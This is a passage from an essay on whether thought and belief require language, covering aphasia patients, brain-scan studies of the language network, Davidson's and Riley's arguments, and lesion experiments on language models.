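| Matching spoken words to pictures (of 66; chance 16.5) | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| Understanding spoken sentences like the lion one (of 100; chance 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Addition (of 20) | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Subtraction (of 20) | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Multiplication (of 20) | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Division (of 20) | 19 | 11 | 16 |
| Sums with brackets (of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

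Few of the mistakes on the bracketed sums came from ignoring the brackets. The men probably weren't doing the sums in words, either. S.O. could write the right number word for only 14% of the quantities he saw, but he wrote the right digit every time.

Understanding other minds is closer to our subject, because it can require a person to represent somebody else's false belief. In one common test, a pillbox contains buttons, and the patient has to work out what someone who hasn't looked inside will think it contains. Varley's team used two cards to explain the question to S.A., one with a thought bubble and one marked "really". He guessed how many balls were in a bag next to the first card, then counted them next to the second. He then scored well above chance on the test, and M.R. got all five of his questions right.

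Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2006) report in *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning* that a third patient, P.H., did almost perfectly on such tests despite a severely impaired grasp of embedded clauses, as in "She thinks that the box is empty". This matters because Jill de Villiers argues that people need sophisticated syntax to reason about false beliefs, and embedded clauses are the obvious candidate for that syntax.

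The game that Willems and colleagues used needed less explanation than these tests. Two players move tokens around a three-by-three grid on a computer. Only the sender knows where both tokens should end up, and he has to show the receiver by moving his own token. Four men with severe aphasia succeeded in 66% to 85% of rounds as sender and 79% to 83% as receiver, while guessing would have worked at most 12.5% of the time. Like healthy players, they paused on the square where the receiver should go, and the pause served only as a signal. S.T., the one with global aphasia, could say only social words such as "yes", but he succeeded in about four out of five rounds in both roles.

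Adams still worries that if patients in such studies understood what to do, they may have been representing the instructions in language. Varley told him that it took gestures and drawings to explain the tasks, which would hardly have been necessary if the patients had understood ordinary instructions. The patients' remaining vocabulary is harder to dismiss, because the three men in the arithmetic study matched about nine in ten spoken words to the right picture. Their results therefore count more against the view that thought needs grammar than against the view that it needs words.

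In an older study that Adams also describes, the patients did have global aphasia. In 1973 Glass, Gazzaniga and Premack taught seven of them to use paper shapes as words. The patients could not follow the simplest English sentence, but they could sort pictures into animals and plants, or into edible and inedible things. Five of them learned a symbol for "not", and they learned to handle strings like "Andrea stir water" with about 80% accuracy. Their concepts had evidently survived, but so had some ability to use symbols.

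This evidence comes from very few people, and one of them, S.A., took part in the studies of 2000, 2005 and 2011. One man who reasons well without grammar is enough to refute the claim that nobody can, just as, in Adams's example, a single white raven refutes the claim that all ravens are black. But one case doesn't show how common such people are.

### Finding the language network

Researchers can use brain scans to ask a similar question about healthy people. Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, spent years developing a way to find the language areas in each person's brain, as she explains in Scientific American's *You Don't Need Words to Think*. A volunteer lies in a scanner, which tracks blood flow, and reads sentences and then lists of made-up words. The areas that respond more to the sentences are that person's language network, usually several patches in the left frontal and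 temporal lobes. Researchers locate these patches in each person separately because their positions vary, and averaging many brains can blur language areas into their neighbours. The volunteer then does sums or a sudoku while the researchers measure activity in the same patches.

Fedorenko expected language and complex thought to use the same brain regions. She looked for a region that handles hierarchical structure in language, mathematics and music, and concluded that there isn't one. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), she, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson combine the brain scans with the patient studies. The language network hardly responds when people do arithmetic or reason about other minds, and some people who have lost most of the network can still do both. They also note that good language can coexist with poor reasoning, and that languages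 have many features that make messages easy to produce and understand. They conclude that language is a tool for communication, that complex thought does not require it, and that it reflects the sophistication of human thinking but is not its source.

The evidence supports this last claim least. Language might be well suited to communication and also help people think, and nearly all the patients and volunteers were adults who had learned to reason while learning to talk.

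Formal logic is a good test of what people keep when they lose language, because it uses words such as "if", "not" and "therefore". In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) scanned 29 healthy adults and tested two men with profound aphasia, G.S., aged 50, and S.A., aged 78. In one task, the men saw a list of numbers change into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule. S.A. solved 19 of 25 rules and G.S. solved 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from a comparison group of 40 people. Michalowski reports in *Separating logic and language* that the men could also convey rules with gestures or a sketch. They scored 25 and 26 out of 30 on a test of completing geometric patterns, well above average for their ages.

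In the scanner, working out a rule raised activity in the language network slightly more than applying a known rule did. The difference between sentences and made-up words was over four times as large. To test deduction, the volunteers judged arguments of the form "If A, then not B; B; so not A". The network responded to these as it does to other sentences, but no more to hard arguments than to easy ones. The patients never took this test because it was in words, so Kean and colleagues' evidence on pure deduction comes only from the scans. They accept that the scanner could miss brief bursts of activity in the language network. In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning*, Coetzee, Johnson and colleagues (2022) used magnetic pulses to briefly disturb brain activity, and their results also fit a separation between language and deduction.

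Activity in the language network during a task does not prove that the task needs it. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the network responded when healthy people judged whether a pictured event was plausible, although there were no words to read. But two people with global aphasia judged the pictures nearly as well as healthy people did.

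Sarah Aliko and colleagues (2023) argue that the so-called language regions are an artefact of averaging. They think language involves most of the brain, in places that vary with the material, and that averages show only the hubs that coordinate the activity. If so, low activity in those hubs is weaker evidence that someone isn't using language. In *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, Hino, Umejima and colleagues (2025) gave picture quizzes to native signers of Japanese Sign Language. They argue that conscious thinking critically involves linguistic factors, even in tasks without words. The patients are good evidence against this claim, since someone who has lost grammar is unlikely to be using it silently. Evidence from the patients is a less complete reply to Aliko and colleagues, because a stroke on the left side would leave some of such a widespread system intact.

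### Patients whose reasoning suffers too

Many people with aphasia do reason badly. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) gave 60 stroke patients Picture Arrangement, the test on which S.A. had done so well. The 37 with aphasia averaged 35% of the available points, and the 23 without it averaged 61%. A larger group sorted cards by a rule that they had to discover and that changed without warning. Those with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the 6 categories, compared with 4.4 for the rest, and the patients with the poorest language comprehension did worst.

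Sorting things by a single feature may be especially hard for people with aphasia. Gary Lupyan and Daniel Mirman (2013), in *Linking Language and Categorization*, asked 12 of them to pick out pictures that fitted a description. They did well with "farm animals", which have a lot in common, and badly with "things that are green". Those who had more trouble naming objects did worse. The neurologist Henry Head had proposed something similar in the early twentieth century. According to *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language and Other Brain Asymmetries?*, he thought that people with aphasia could manage tasks that needed only simple perception but failed when they had to use a symbol as an intermediate step.

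Baldo and colleagues suspect that inner speech helps people keep track of a problem. They cite experiments in which healthy people reasoned worse while repeating nonsense syllables. They also cite the neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor, who recalled that a stroke silenced her inner voice and changed how she thought. The writer Tom Lubbock, who was losing his language to a brain tumour, wrote that his thoughts were as limitless as ever. Kean and colleagues reply that many of the syllable experiments lack a comparison task of equal difficulty, and that repeating syllables mostly occupies brain areas for articulation. They attribute the patients' poor scores to anatomy, because language areas lie close to areas for other abilities and a stroke can damage both.

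Baldo and colleagues corrected for the size of the brain damage, but not for its exact location. Their contrast between reasoning and seeing is also problematic, because by the published norms, fewer of the patients with aphasia were significantly impaired on Picture Arrangement (13.5%) than on spotting what is missing from a drawing (18.9%), which demands less reasoning.

Results for numbers and for reasoning about other minds are similarly mixed. Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025), in *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, found that stroke patients with worse aphasia were worse with exact numbers but not with approximate ones. In *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia*, 14 people with a degenerative form of aphasia did worse than healthy people on wordless false-belief videos, and their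 syntax best predicted their scores. But a degenerative disease can spread through several systems. Of the 44 patients in the Boston University Center for Brain Recovery's *Theory of Mind Deficits in People with Post-Stroke Aphasia*, 22% failed one wordless false-belief task and 36% failed another, with no significant link to the severity of their aphasia. But most had mild aphasia, which makes a link harder to detect.

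These averages are compatible with S.A.'s scores. Language may help most people to reason, and people who lose it may often lose other abilities too, even though some people reason well without it.

### Growing up without language

S.A. had used language for decades before he lost it. His case shows that an adult can think after losing language, but not whether his thinking could have developed without it. Varley and colleagues likewise say that number words and grammar may help children learn arithmetic, even though adults can later do it without them. Ivanova compares language to scaffolding, which a building needs only during construction.

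Many deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign are exposed to a full language late. Ivanova reports that they often fall behind in mathematics, because keeping track of exact numbers above four requires number words, and that they have trouble imagining what other people think. *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009) followed deaf people in Nicaragua who were learning a new sign language. Adults who had grown up with an early form of it used few signs for mental states and failed a false-belief test that required little language. Over two years, those whose language developed also got better at understanding false beliefs. The adults had plenty of social experience, so a lack of it does not explain why they failed at first.

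Baldo and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a deaf woman they call Chelsea, who had no exposure to language until she was 32. She later learned many words but very little grammar. On a test of visual patterns, she got every item right when she just had to complete a pattern, but only 20% when she had to reason about relations. She was consistently impaired on Picture Arrangement, although she was average or better at spotting missing parts. Her parents, who had little schooling themselves, scored normally on both. Chelsea had no schooling before 32, so her lack of language may not be the whole explanation.

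Before she had any language, Chelsea did household chores and looked after younger siblings. She probably could not have done this without beliefs about where things were and what the children needed. Growing up without language seems to limit some kinds of reasoning, including reasoning about beliefs, much more than it limits having beliefs.

### Davidson's argument that belief needs language

The philosopher Donald Davidson would have disagreed. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) he argued that a creature without language has no beliefs at all. The argument runs roughly like this:

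1. A creature has beliefs only if it understands that a belief can be mistaken, and so has the concept of belief.
2. It can have that concept only if it grasps the difference between how things are and how someone takes them to be.
3. It can grasp this difference only by interpreting what others say about a world they share.

It follows that only a creature that interprets speech has beliefs. To support the first premise, Davidson imagines believing he has a coin in his pocket and then finding the pocket empty. He is surprised, and he takes surprise to involve noticing that what he believed was false. He admits he doesn't know how to prove the third premise, but he can't see how else anyone could arrive at the idea of objective truth.

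Davidson also discusses an example from Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a cat and barks up an oak, while the cat is in a nearby maple. We would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. But does it think of the tree as an oak, or as the oldest tree in sight? Davidson thought that without many other beliefs about trees, nothing could make the dog's state a belief about a tree. One reply is that English words may fit the dog's belief only loosely. A small child who says her father is a doctor doesn't have an adult's idea of a doctor either, but few people conclude that she has no belief about his job.

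Animal behavior also counts against the first premise. New Caledonian crows make tools to catch prey, and a crow can give up on a tool that isn't working without having any thoughts about its own beliefs. Changing a belief seems simpler than understanding what a belief is. Adams also reports the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that children learning their first words must already be thinking, because they have to form hypotheses about what the words mean.

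Aphasia bears on the third premise. S.A. cannot interpret "The lion killed the man", but he can work out that someone will be wrong about what is in a pillbox. So a person can keep the concept of belief after losing most of the ability to interpret speech. Davidson could answer that S.A. acquired the concept while he still had language. Evidence from patients like him cannot refute that version, but evidence from infants might. Adams cites experiments in which 18-month-olds looked longer when a person searched for an object where it really was rather than where she had last seen it, as though they expected her to act on a false belief. But the infants may only have learned how people usually behave.

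### Speech without matching belief

People can also keep speaking when their words don't match their beliefs. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently and with normal rhythm, but many of their words are wrong or invented, and they often don't notice. If a man with this condition calls his fork a window but then picks it up and eats with it, he still knows what it is.

Confabulation is harder to spot because the sentences make sense. A person who confabulates gives a false account without intending to deceive. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient, P.S., after surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. They showed a chicken claw to the left half, which produced his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. With one hand he chose a picture of a chicken, and with the other a shovel. He explained that the claw went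 with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The snowy scene had almost certainly led him to choose the shovel, but the half of his brain that produced the explanation had no information about that scene.

Healthy people also give mistaken explanations of their own choices. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) describe shoppers asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. The shoppers may well have believed their explanations, but those explanations were poor evidence of what had led them to choose.

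Some people with delusions assert things that they do not act on. The psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler observed that patients who claimed to be kings or emperors would do menial work on the ward without complaint. People with Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a husband or wife. Some attack the supposed impostor, but many go on living with the supposed impostor and never look for the missing person. Germán Berrios (1991) proposed that delusions are empty speech acts and not beliefs. Lisa Bortolotti (2009) replies that people often fail to act on ordinary beliefs too, and that we still count those as beliefs.

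In all these cases, people check what someone says against how that person acts, but this check isn't perfect either. If a man says that an impostor has replaced his wife but doesn't call the police, he may not really believe it, or he may expect them to laugh at him.

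## The thought experiment of taking language away from a model

We can check a person's words against their actions because people can act without speaking. *Large Language Mistake*, an essay by Benjamin Riley that The Verge published in November 2025, applies a very plain form of the dissociation test to language models. Riley, founder of the venture Cognitive Resonance, argued that people who can no longer speak still think, reason, form beliefs, fall in love and move about the world, but that if you take language away from a language model, "you are left with literally nothing at all".

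Riley was replying to technology executives who had forecast machines more intelligent than people. The essay draws on a commentary by Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, who use evidence from brain scans and patients with aphasia to argue that language is a tool for communication. Riley added that babies explore and experiment before they can talk, and concluded that language models imitate how people communicate without doing any of the thinking that people communicate about. Riley also predicted that models would only ever remix what people had already written, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 count against this.

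About a week later, F. Kay Behm, a federal judge in Michigan, quoted the essay in a ruling. The Volokh Conspiracy's *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions* (2025) reproduces part of the ruling. A man and his mother had filed arguments that cited real cases but misstated what the courts had decided, and Behm fined them $300 each. Behm wrote that a person who overstates a case may at least have reasoned from it, whereas a language model just puts together a plausible sentence. The fines didn't depend on this theory, because litigants have to check their citations whether or not the program that wrote them can reason.

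Two years before Riley, *Large Language Models* (van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2023) argued more cautiously that tests of a language model's common sense, or of its grasp of what other people think, confound language with thought. Someone with aphasia may still be able to compose music, so researchers can look for thought in a task that involves no words. With a language model, they have to describe a situation in words and then read the answer in words. A correct answer might come from something like reasoning, or from verbal links between the question and the answer, and the researchers can't easily tell which.

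One example from Van Dijk and colleagues is a children's version of the pillbox test, in which a child learns that a Smarties box holds a pencil and has to say what a friend will expect to find in it. We know from experience what it is like to keep two conflicting beliefs apart, so we have some idea of what the test measures in a child. When a language model answers "Smarties", it is much less clear what the test has measured. The researchers take no position on whether models think, and they recommend that others also withhold judgment.

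### The argument in premises

Riley was writing about intelligence in general and didn't set the argument out formally. Applied to belief, it goes roughly like this:

1. People who lose their language can keep their beliefs.
2. Anything that is really a belief can survive the loss of its owner's language.
3. When a language model loses its language, nothing survives.

It follows that a language model has no beliefs. Riley states versions of the first and third premises but not the second, which the conclusion requires.

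The patient studies support the first premise if it means only that some people keep many of their beliefs, not that their thinking is unchanged. Nautilus describes a woman named Phillips who developed global aphasia and lost her inner monologue for several months, during which she couldn't process her thoughts in the usual way. The article does not suggest that she stopped believing things.

The second premise is much harder to defend. Human beliefs can outlast language, but that doesn't show that every possible belief must be able to. Something can depend entirely on language and still exist for as long as the language does. If a cook's recipe book burns, she can still make the onion soup she knows by heart. Any recipe recorded only in the book is lost, but it was still a recipe before the fire. Davidson would have rejected the premise, since he held that a creature without language has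 no beliefs.

We have good reason to require that a belief have many different effects. Beliefs guide many kinds of action, so a state whose only effect was to produce one particular sentence would hardly count as a belief. This is why the premise can seem obvious, but it isn't a reason to require that a belief still have those effects after its owner loses language.

### Four ways of taking language away

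"Take language away" could mean several things, so the third premise is less obvious than it sounds. Riley refers only to the ability to speak when discussing people, but to language itself when discussing models. The difference is easier to see in the example of a woman who knows that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

The mildest change is to block the output. Suppose the woman can neither speak nor write for a week. She still knows that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and she will still take the train there if she has to visit the Spanish parliament. To do the same to a model, a programmer could let the network process "The capital of Spain is" but stop the program from picking the next token. The network would still compute a high probability for "Madrid", and its weights would be unchanged. The model would keep whatever knowledge it had, so the third premise is false if taking language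 away means blocking the output.

A second possibility is to damage the grammar. The woman might have a stroke that leaves her, like S.A., unable to tell who did what to whom in "The lion killed the man". She might no longer distinguish "Madrid is the capital of Spain" from "Spain is the capital of Madrid", but she would still catch the right train. The equivalent for a model would be to disable the parts of the network that handle word order and agreement, and see whether it still connects Spain with Madrid. Only an experiment could show what would happen. An ordinary chatbot will usually answer "capital Spain what" correctly, but this only shows that an intact network can handle an ungrammatical question.

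Deleting the vocabulary is more drastic. Suppose the woman loses every word, both the ones she hears and the ones she says. She has lost part of the fact, because she no longer knows the city is called "Madrid". But she may remember the palace and the parliament building. If someone shows her a map of France with Paris circled and a map of Italy with Rome circled, then gives her a map of Spain and a pencil, she may well circle Madrid.

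A text-only model can't take the map test. Its network begins by looking up each token in a table that turns it into a list of numbers, and ends by turning another list of numbers into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Deleting both steps would leave the layers in between untouched, and whatever connects Spain with Madrid might still be there. But the model couldn't receive questions or give answers, so it would appear to know nothing. A model that also takes in images could at least receive the maps, though it would need a way to mark its answer without using tokens.

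*The Larger Language Mistake*, a reply to Riley by the writer rollofthedice2, describes an experiment that comes close to deleting the vocabulary from the input alone. The writer gave Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, the software engineer Doug Zongker's parody of a scientific paper, in which every content word is "chicken". The model concluded that the original was almost certainly about compressing images or video, based on features such as the layout of a flow diagram and numbers that looked like screen resolutions and compression ratios. This suggests that a model can infer something from a text that has lost nearly all its words. However, this is only one conversation, and the parody is famous enough that people may have discussed it in the training text. The model also still had all of its own vocabulary when it answered.

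The most extreme option is to remove everything the model learned from text. For a text-only model, this means undoing the training, which returns the weights to their random starting values. The model loses the link between Spain and Madrid, along with everything else it learned. In this sense Riley is right that nothing remains, apart from an untrained network that produces gibberish.

### What the same loss would do to a person

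Aphasia can block a person's speech, damage her grammar and, when severe, cut her off from most of her vocabulary. But it is very different from having her training undone, because she keeps much of what she learned through words. S.A. must have learned many of the things he knew about the world from teachers, newspapers and colleagues, and the stroke didn't remove that knowledge.

The argument therefore compares two different losses. In its premise about people, a person loses language but keeps what she has already learned, while its premise about models is clearly true only if the model loses its past learning too. If both keep their past learning, we don't yet know that nothing would remain of the model. To remove past learning from both, we need to know what it would mean for a person to lose everything she had learned from text.

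One answer is that she would lose whatever she had read or been told. She would keep many beliefs, such as that fire burns and that her kitchen is at the back of the house. But she would almost certainly not know that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Laws and conventions make a city a capital, and hardly anyone learns of these except through language. She could walk around Madrid for a month, see that it was big and full of official buildings, and still not know it was the capital. On this fact, and on much of what people learn at school, she and the model would do equally badly.

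Riley's babies are a better comparison for this kind of loss than the patients are. A baby has learned almost nothing from words, but seems to have some beliefs, for example about where a toy has gone. Chelsea, the deaf woman who had no language until she was 32, did chores and looked after children. A text-only model has no similar beliefs from before or outside its training, which is a real difference between such models and people.

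The difference is that a model learns only from text, while a baby also learns through its eyes, ears and hands. A closer human equivalent might therefore be to take away everything the woman had learned from any source. She would be left with whatever a human brain has before it has any experience. This is probably quite a lot compared with an untrained network, because evolution has given people some initial structure, but it wouldn't include any beliefs about Spain. Nobody would conclude that her earlier beliefs had been fake.

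### Is the claim a tautology?

rollofthedice2 objects that Riley's comparison is true by definition and so tells us nothing. If we took the neural activity away from a brain, nothing would be left there either, and this doesn't show that brains can't think.

The objection works against the extreme version of the test, because if "language" covers everything that training put into the network, nothing remains without it. But the comparison with neural activity is slightly unfair to Riley. All human thinking consists of neural activity, whereas language is one of several things that people learn and use. It is informative that a text-only model has just one kind of input and one kind of output while people have several, because someone who had never heard of language models couldn't work this out from a definition. It doesn't follow, though, that a system with one kind of input has no beliefs.

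The claim is also becoming less true of the systems people use. If engineers could remove only what a model had learned from text, a model that had also learned from photographs would keep something. What it learned from each would be hard to separate, though, because such models often learn from pictures with captions.

### Separate brain areas and separate information

Riley also argues that because language and reasoning use different networks in the human brain, a machine that has learned only language hasn't learned to reason. rollofthedice2 replies that separate brain networks don't imply separate information. Fedorenko and her co-authors themselves say that language reflects the sophistication of human thought, and a reflection has to share some structure with what it reflects. For example, sentences are built from smaller parts partly because the thoughts they express are too.

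The brain areas that process "Madrid is the capital of Spain" may be different from the ones that plan a trip there, but the sentence still contains a fact that is useful for planning the trip. Similarly, a bank and the postal service are separate organisations, and a strike at one needn't stop work at the other, but anyone who read enough of the customer balances sent by post could learn a lot about the bank. A network trained on billions of sentences like the one about Madrid might pick up the facts in them, and might also pick up patterns of good reasoning from written arguments.

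Riley answers that a lot of human knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, isn't in language at all. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, meaning things we know how to do but can't easily explain. rollofthedice2 thinks that a detailed enough description would let a reader infer what riding a bicycle involves. Perhaps it would, but the reader probably still couldn't ride one. Riley is right that text leaves something out, but most disputes about what models believe concern things that people can and do write down, such as which city is the capital of Spain.

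So the evidence from brain scans doesn't show that a system trained on text learns only how to talk. But the reply to that evidence doesn't show that such a system has beliefs, because a system can carry information without believing it.

### One mechanism for both jobs

Suppose a model had beliefs, and the parts of the network that stored them were the same parts that produced its grammar. Any damage to the grammar would then damage the beliefs too, and the model would fail the dissociation test even though it had beliefs.

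If the lights in a house go out while the fridge keeps running, the two don't depend on the same fuse. The fridge would go off with the lights if they shared a fuse, but that wouldn't mean it had never worked. Similarly, a patient can lose two abilities together for several reasons. Kean and colleagues attributed poor reasoning in some people with aphasia to damage to neighbouring parts of the brain.

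Human brains seem to keep language and much of thought apart. This may be because our ancestors could perceive and plan long before they could talk, so language was added to a brain that already had beliefs. A text-only model instead learns words and facts at the same time, from the same sentences, by adjusting the same weights. It might still store them separately, but there is no reason to require this before counting it as believing anything.

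A representationalist might insist on something close to this, because on that view a belief has to be available for reasoning and so can't be tied to one form of words. But a state can be available for many uses without being stored apart from language, just as the single fuse in the second house serves the fridge, the lights and the oven. We can find out whether a state is available for many uses by looking at what it contributes to while the system is working normally.

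### Language as a medium of thought

On the arguments so far, a thinker could do without language, at least in principle. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild argues in *Language and Thought* (2024) that language may be much more useful than this suggests for some kinds of thinking. He draws his evidence from AI. By 2024, systems that had never trained on language were excellent at playing Go or recognising faces, but each worked only in a narrow area. The only systems that could draw sensible conclusions about physics, people, numbers and causes alike had trained on large amounts of text.

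Rothschild's explanation is that language leaves out nearly all detail. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits. A poor-quality, fifteen-second video of the theft takes about 12 million, most of which describe things like the thief's jacket and the colour of the wall. Someone working out what will happen next has far fewer possibilities to consider if they start from the message. Chess notation is also very compact, but it can describe only chess, whereas a language can describe almost anything. Language therefore makes it feasible for a network to learn general inference with the computing power available.

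This goes against a common view about why language is compact. Steven Pinker has argued that we compress our thoughts into words because speech is slow, and that the brain has no such need internally because its parts can exchange huge amounts of information directly. Rothschild replies that even if the brain can move all that information around, it still has to draw conclusions from it, which is easier without the irrelevant detail.

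Rothschild accepts that people with aphasia can think, and says his view is compatible with the claim that no tested form of thought requires language. He holds that language makes some inferences much easier but is not the only way to make them. He quotes Charles Darwin, who compared a long train of thought without words to a long calculation without figures or algebra.

Darwin's comparison also shows what is wrong with the second premise of Riley's argument. Most people can multiply two five-digit numbers with pencil and paper but not in their heads, yet they are still calculating when they use the paper. Similarly, if a language model thinks in words, removing the words would stop the thinking, but that would not be evidence that the model hadn't been thinking before. The comparison applies most directly to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In a note from May 2026,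 Rothschild says that such models support his conclusions.

He also points out that a language model can't learn a language without learning a great deal about the world, because the sentences it learns from are about the world. It learns which words go together in English and which city goes with Spain from the same text. Removing that text would therefore remove the model's information about everything, so calling this "taking away its language" is misleading. Rothschild notes that children also learn about the world from the sentences that teach them to talk, but they have other ways of learning about it.

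Rothschild's argument has two limits. First, it depends on AI systems without language continuing to do badly at general reasoning. He says that a system trained only on video would refute it if the system could continue scenes in ways that showed a good grasp of causes, people and numbers. Second, he uses "reasoning" to mean only producing reasonable conclusions, and sets aside whether a system that does so has mental states. A sceptic about belief could accept everything he says about inference and still deny that the model believes its conclusions.

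### The lack of an independent check

A defender of the test can give up the second premise and still argue that we lack independent evidence for checking a text-only model's answers. When the woman says that Madrid is the capital of Spain, we can compare her words with the train she takes. If she has a stroke and can no longer say it, we can give her the maps. Her words and her other behaviour are separate sources of evidence, and they usually agree. With a text-only model, we have only more text. If we doubt an answer and rephrase the question, the second answer comes from the same process and may be wrong for the same reason.

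Van Dijk and colleagues made essentially this point, and it is the best version of Riley's argument. It replaces a claim about what beliefs are with a claim about what we are in a position to know.

Better text-based tests can reduce some of the problem. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest rewriting test questions so that the model can't have seen them before, asking each one in several wordings, and running it many times, as a psychologist would test many people. They also recommend checking how confident the model is, since a wrong answer given with 51% confidence is very different from one given with 99%. These measures help rule out memorised answers and lucky phrasing, but they don't provide evidence outside language, and van Dijk and colleagues describe rewriting the tests as only a beginning.

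Tests on children have a milder form of the same problem. A child may fail the Smarties test because she doesn't understand the question. Psychologists therefore test her language and memory separately, and use several versions of the task, some of which rely on pictures or on where she looks.

We can also attribute beliefs to someone without independent checks. Someone who knows a pen friend only through her letters has never seen her act on a belief, for example by catching a train, but doesn't doubt that she has beliefs. The letters are convincing because we already know that people write letters and have beliefs. We have no such background knowledge about language models, so we have to rely more on their text as evidence. This is a good reason to be more cautious about attributing beliefs to a model than to a pen friend, but not a reason to think that the model has none.

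A check can also be useful even if it involves language. Suppose a user asks an assistant that can make bookings to find her a hotel within walking distance of the Spanish parliament, and it books one in Madrid. The request and the booking commands were in words, but nobody asked what the capital of Spain was, and that information still affected what the assistant did. A defender of the test can fairly reply that the assistant may have learned from travel writing which hotels are near the parliament. One booking wouldn't settle this, but a long series of unfamiliar tasks that all depended on the same fact would be harder to explain in that way.

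### What a failed test would show

Whether a failure is evidence against belief depends on which version of the test the model failed. Suppose engineers undo all of a model's training, so that nothing about Spain remains. Riley's "nothing at all" is true of this version, but undoing all the training made that result certain whether or not the trained model had beliefs. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the failure leaves the odds of belief unchanged.

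The lack of wordless evidence is a similar case. A text-only model couldn't circle a city on a map whether or not it had beliefs about Spain, so its failure to circle one isn't evidence either way. We simply have less evidence about the model than we would have about a person.

Damaging the grammar is more promising, because the result isn't settled in advance. It is also a version of the test that researchers can carry out, by switching off chosen parts of a network and then asking it about Spain again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model which stores its facts apart from its grammar would still connect Spain with Madrid after the damage with probability 0.8, and that a model which uses the same parts for both would do so with probability 0.2. If the connection survives, this favours separate storage by 4 to 1, and if it is lost, this favours shared parts by the same ratio. Neither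 result would show whether the stored fact was a belief, since shared parts might hold beliefs and separate parts might hold mere information.

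## Lesion experiments on language models

Anyone with a copy of a language model can disable part of it, ask it questions and then restore it. Researchers call the disabling a lesion or an ablation. This experiment, which would be unethical on a healthy person, allows a more controlled dissociation test than a stroke does, because the researcher chooses the damage and can ask the same network the same questions before and after.

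### How to disable part of a network

Each layer of a typical language model contains attention heads and feed-forward neurons. The attention heads bring in information from earlier words, which lets the model tell that "The keys on the cabinet" needs "are" and not "is". Feed-forward neurons then process the result at each position separately, and some researchers think they also store facts. To disable a head or a neuron, a researcher overwrites its output or changes the weights that produce it.

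Setting a neuron's output to zero removes whatever information the neuron carried, but it can also give later layers an input that never occurred in training. Suppose the output normally lies between 4 and 6, and after it is set to zero the model can no longer name the capital of Spain. The neuron may have had something to do with capitals, or the strange input may have disrupted everything after it. As Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle explain in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), we can't tell which from the drop in performance alone. Replacing the output with its average, perhaps 5, usually does less of this unrelated damage.

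Activation patching avoids the problem by using neuron values from a similar sentence. The researcher runs the model on "The keys on the cabinet" but gives some neurons the values they had for "The key on the cabinet". If the model now prefers "is" to "are", those neurons carried the information that the subject was plural.

Patching, however, detects only the parts of the network whose activity differs between the two sentences. A neuron that helps the network read any English sentence would have much the same value in both, so swapping the values would have little effect even if the model needed that neuron. When a patching study finds that a lesion spared some ability, that ability may therefore still depend on the lesioned neurons.

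### What a clean result would need

Suppose a lesion makes a model's grammar much worse but leaves its answers about capital cities alone. This might mean that grammar and facts depend on different parts, or only that the questions about capitals were easier and would have survived any mild damage. To rule out the second explanation, researchers need another lesion that does the reverse. Neurologists call such a pair a double dissociation. With invented numbers, a clean one would look like this:

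| Lesion | Grammar test (chance 50%) | Facts test (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90% |
| Random parts | 94% | 89% |
| Grammar parts | 60% | 88% |
| Fact parts | 94% | 40% |

The random lesion disables as many parts as the other lesions do, so it measures how much harm damage of that size causes regardless of location. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), disabling neurons that seemed important for verbs changed the part of speech in 46.3% of cases, while disabling random neurons changed it in 4.5%. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) adds a further control, a lesion of the units least active during the task.

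The facts test also must not depend on fluent answers, because a model with ruined grammar will write a bad answer about Spain whatever information it has. Researchers can instead offer four options and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A to D, so that it doesn't need to write an answer. This is a little like asking a patient to point, except that the model still has to read the question.

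Even a table like this one wouldn't prove that the model has a separate store of facts. David Plaut and Tim Shallice lesioned small networks in 1993 and found that different degrees of damage can produce opposite patterns of loss in a network without separate modules, as *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) notes.

### The search for a language network

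Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) used Fedorenko's method to find the units in language models whose activity differed most between sentences and lists of made-up words. Setting these units to zero made the models much worse at language tasks. The units' activity also predicted recordings from human brains better than the activity of randomly chosen units did. AlKhamissi and colleagues concluded that they had found a language network.

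Hanna and colleagues think this conclusion is premature. A few neurons in most models have outputs up to 20 times larger than those of their neighbours. A method that looks for large differences in activity will tend to pick these outliers, whether or not they have anything special to do with language. Merely recording their values less precisely can ruin a model's performance, so zeroing them would damage language along with nearly everything else. A random lesion is a poor control because outliers are rare and a random choice will mostly miss them. A fairer comparison would disable units with equally large outputs and also test abilities other than language.

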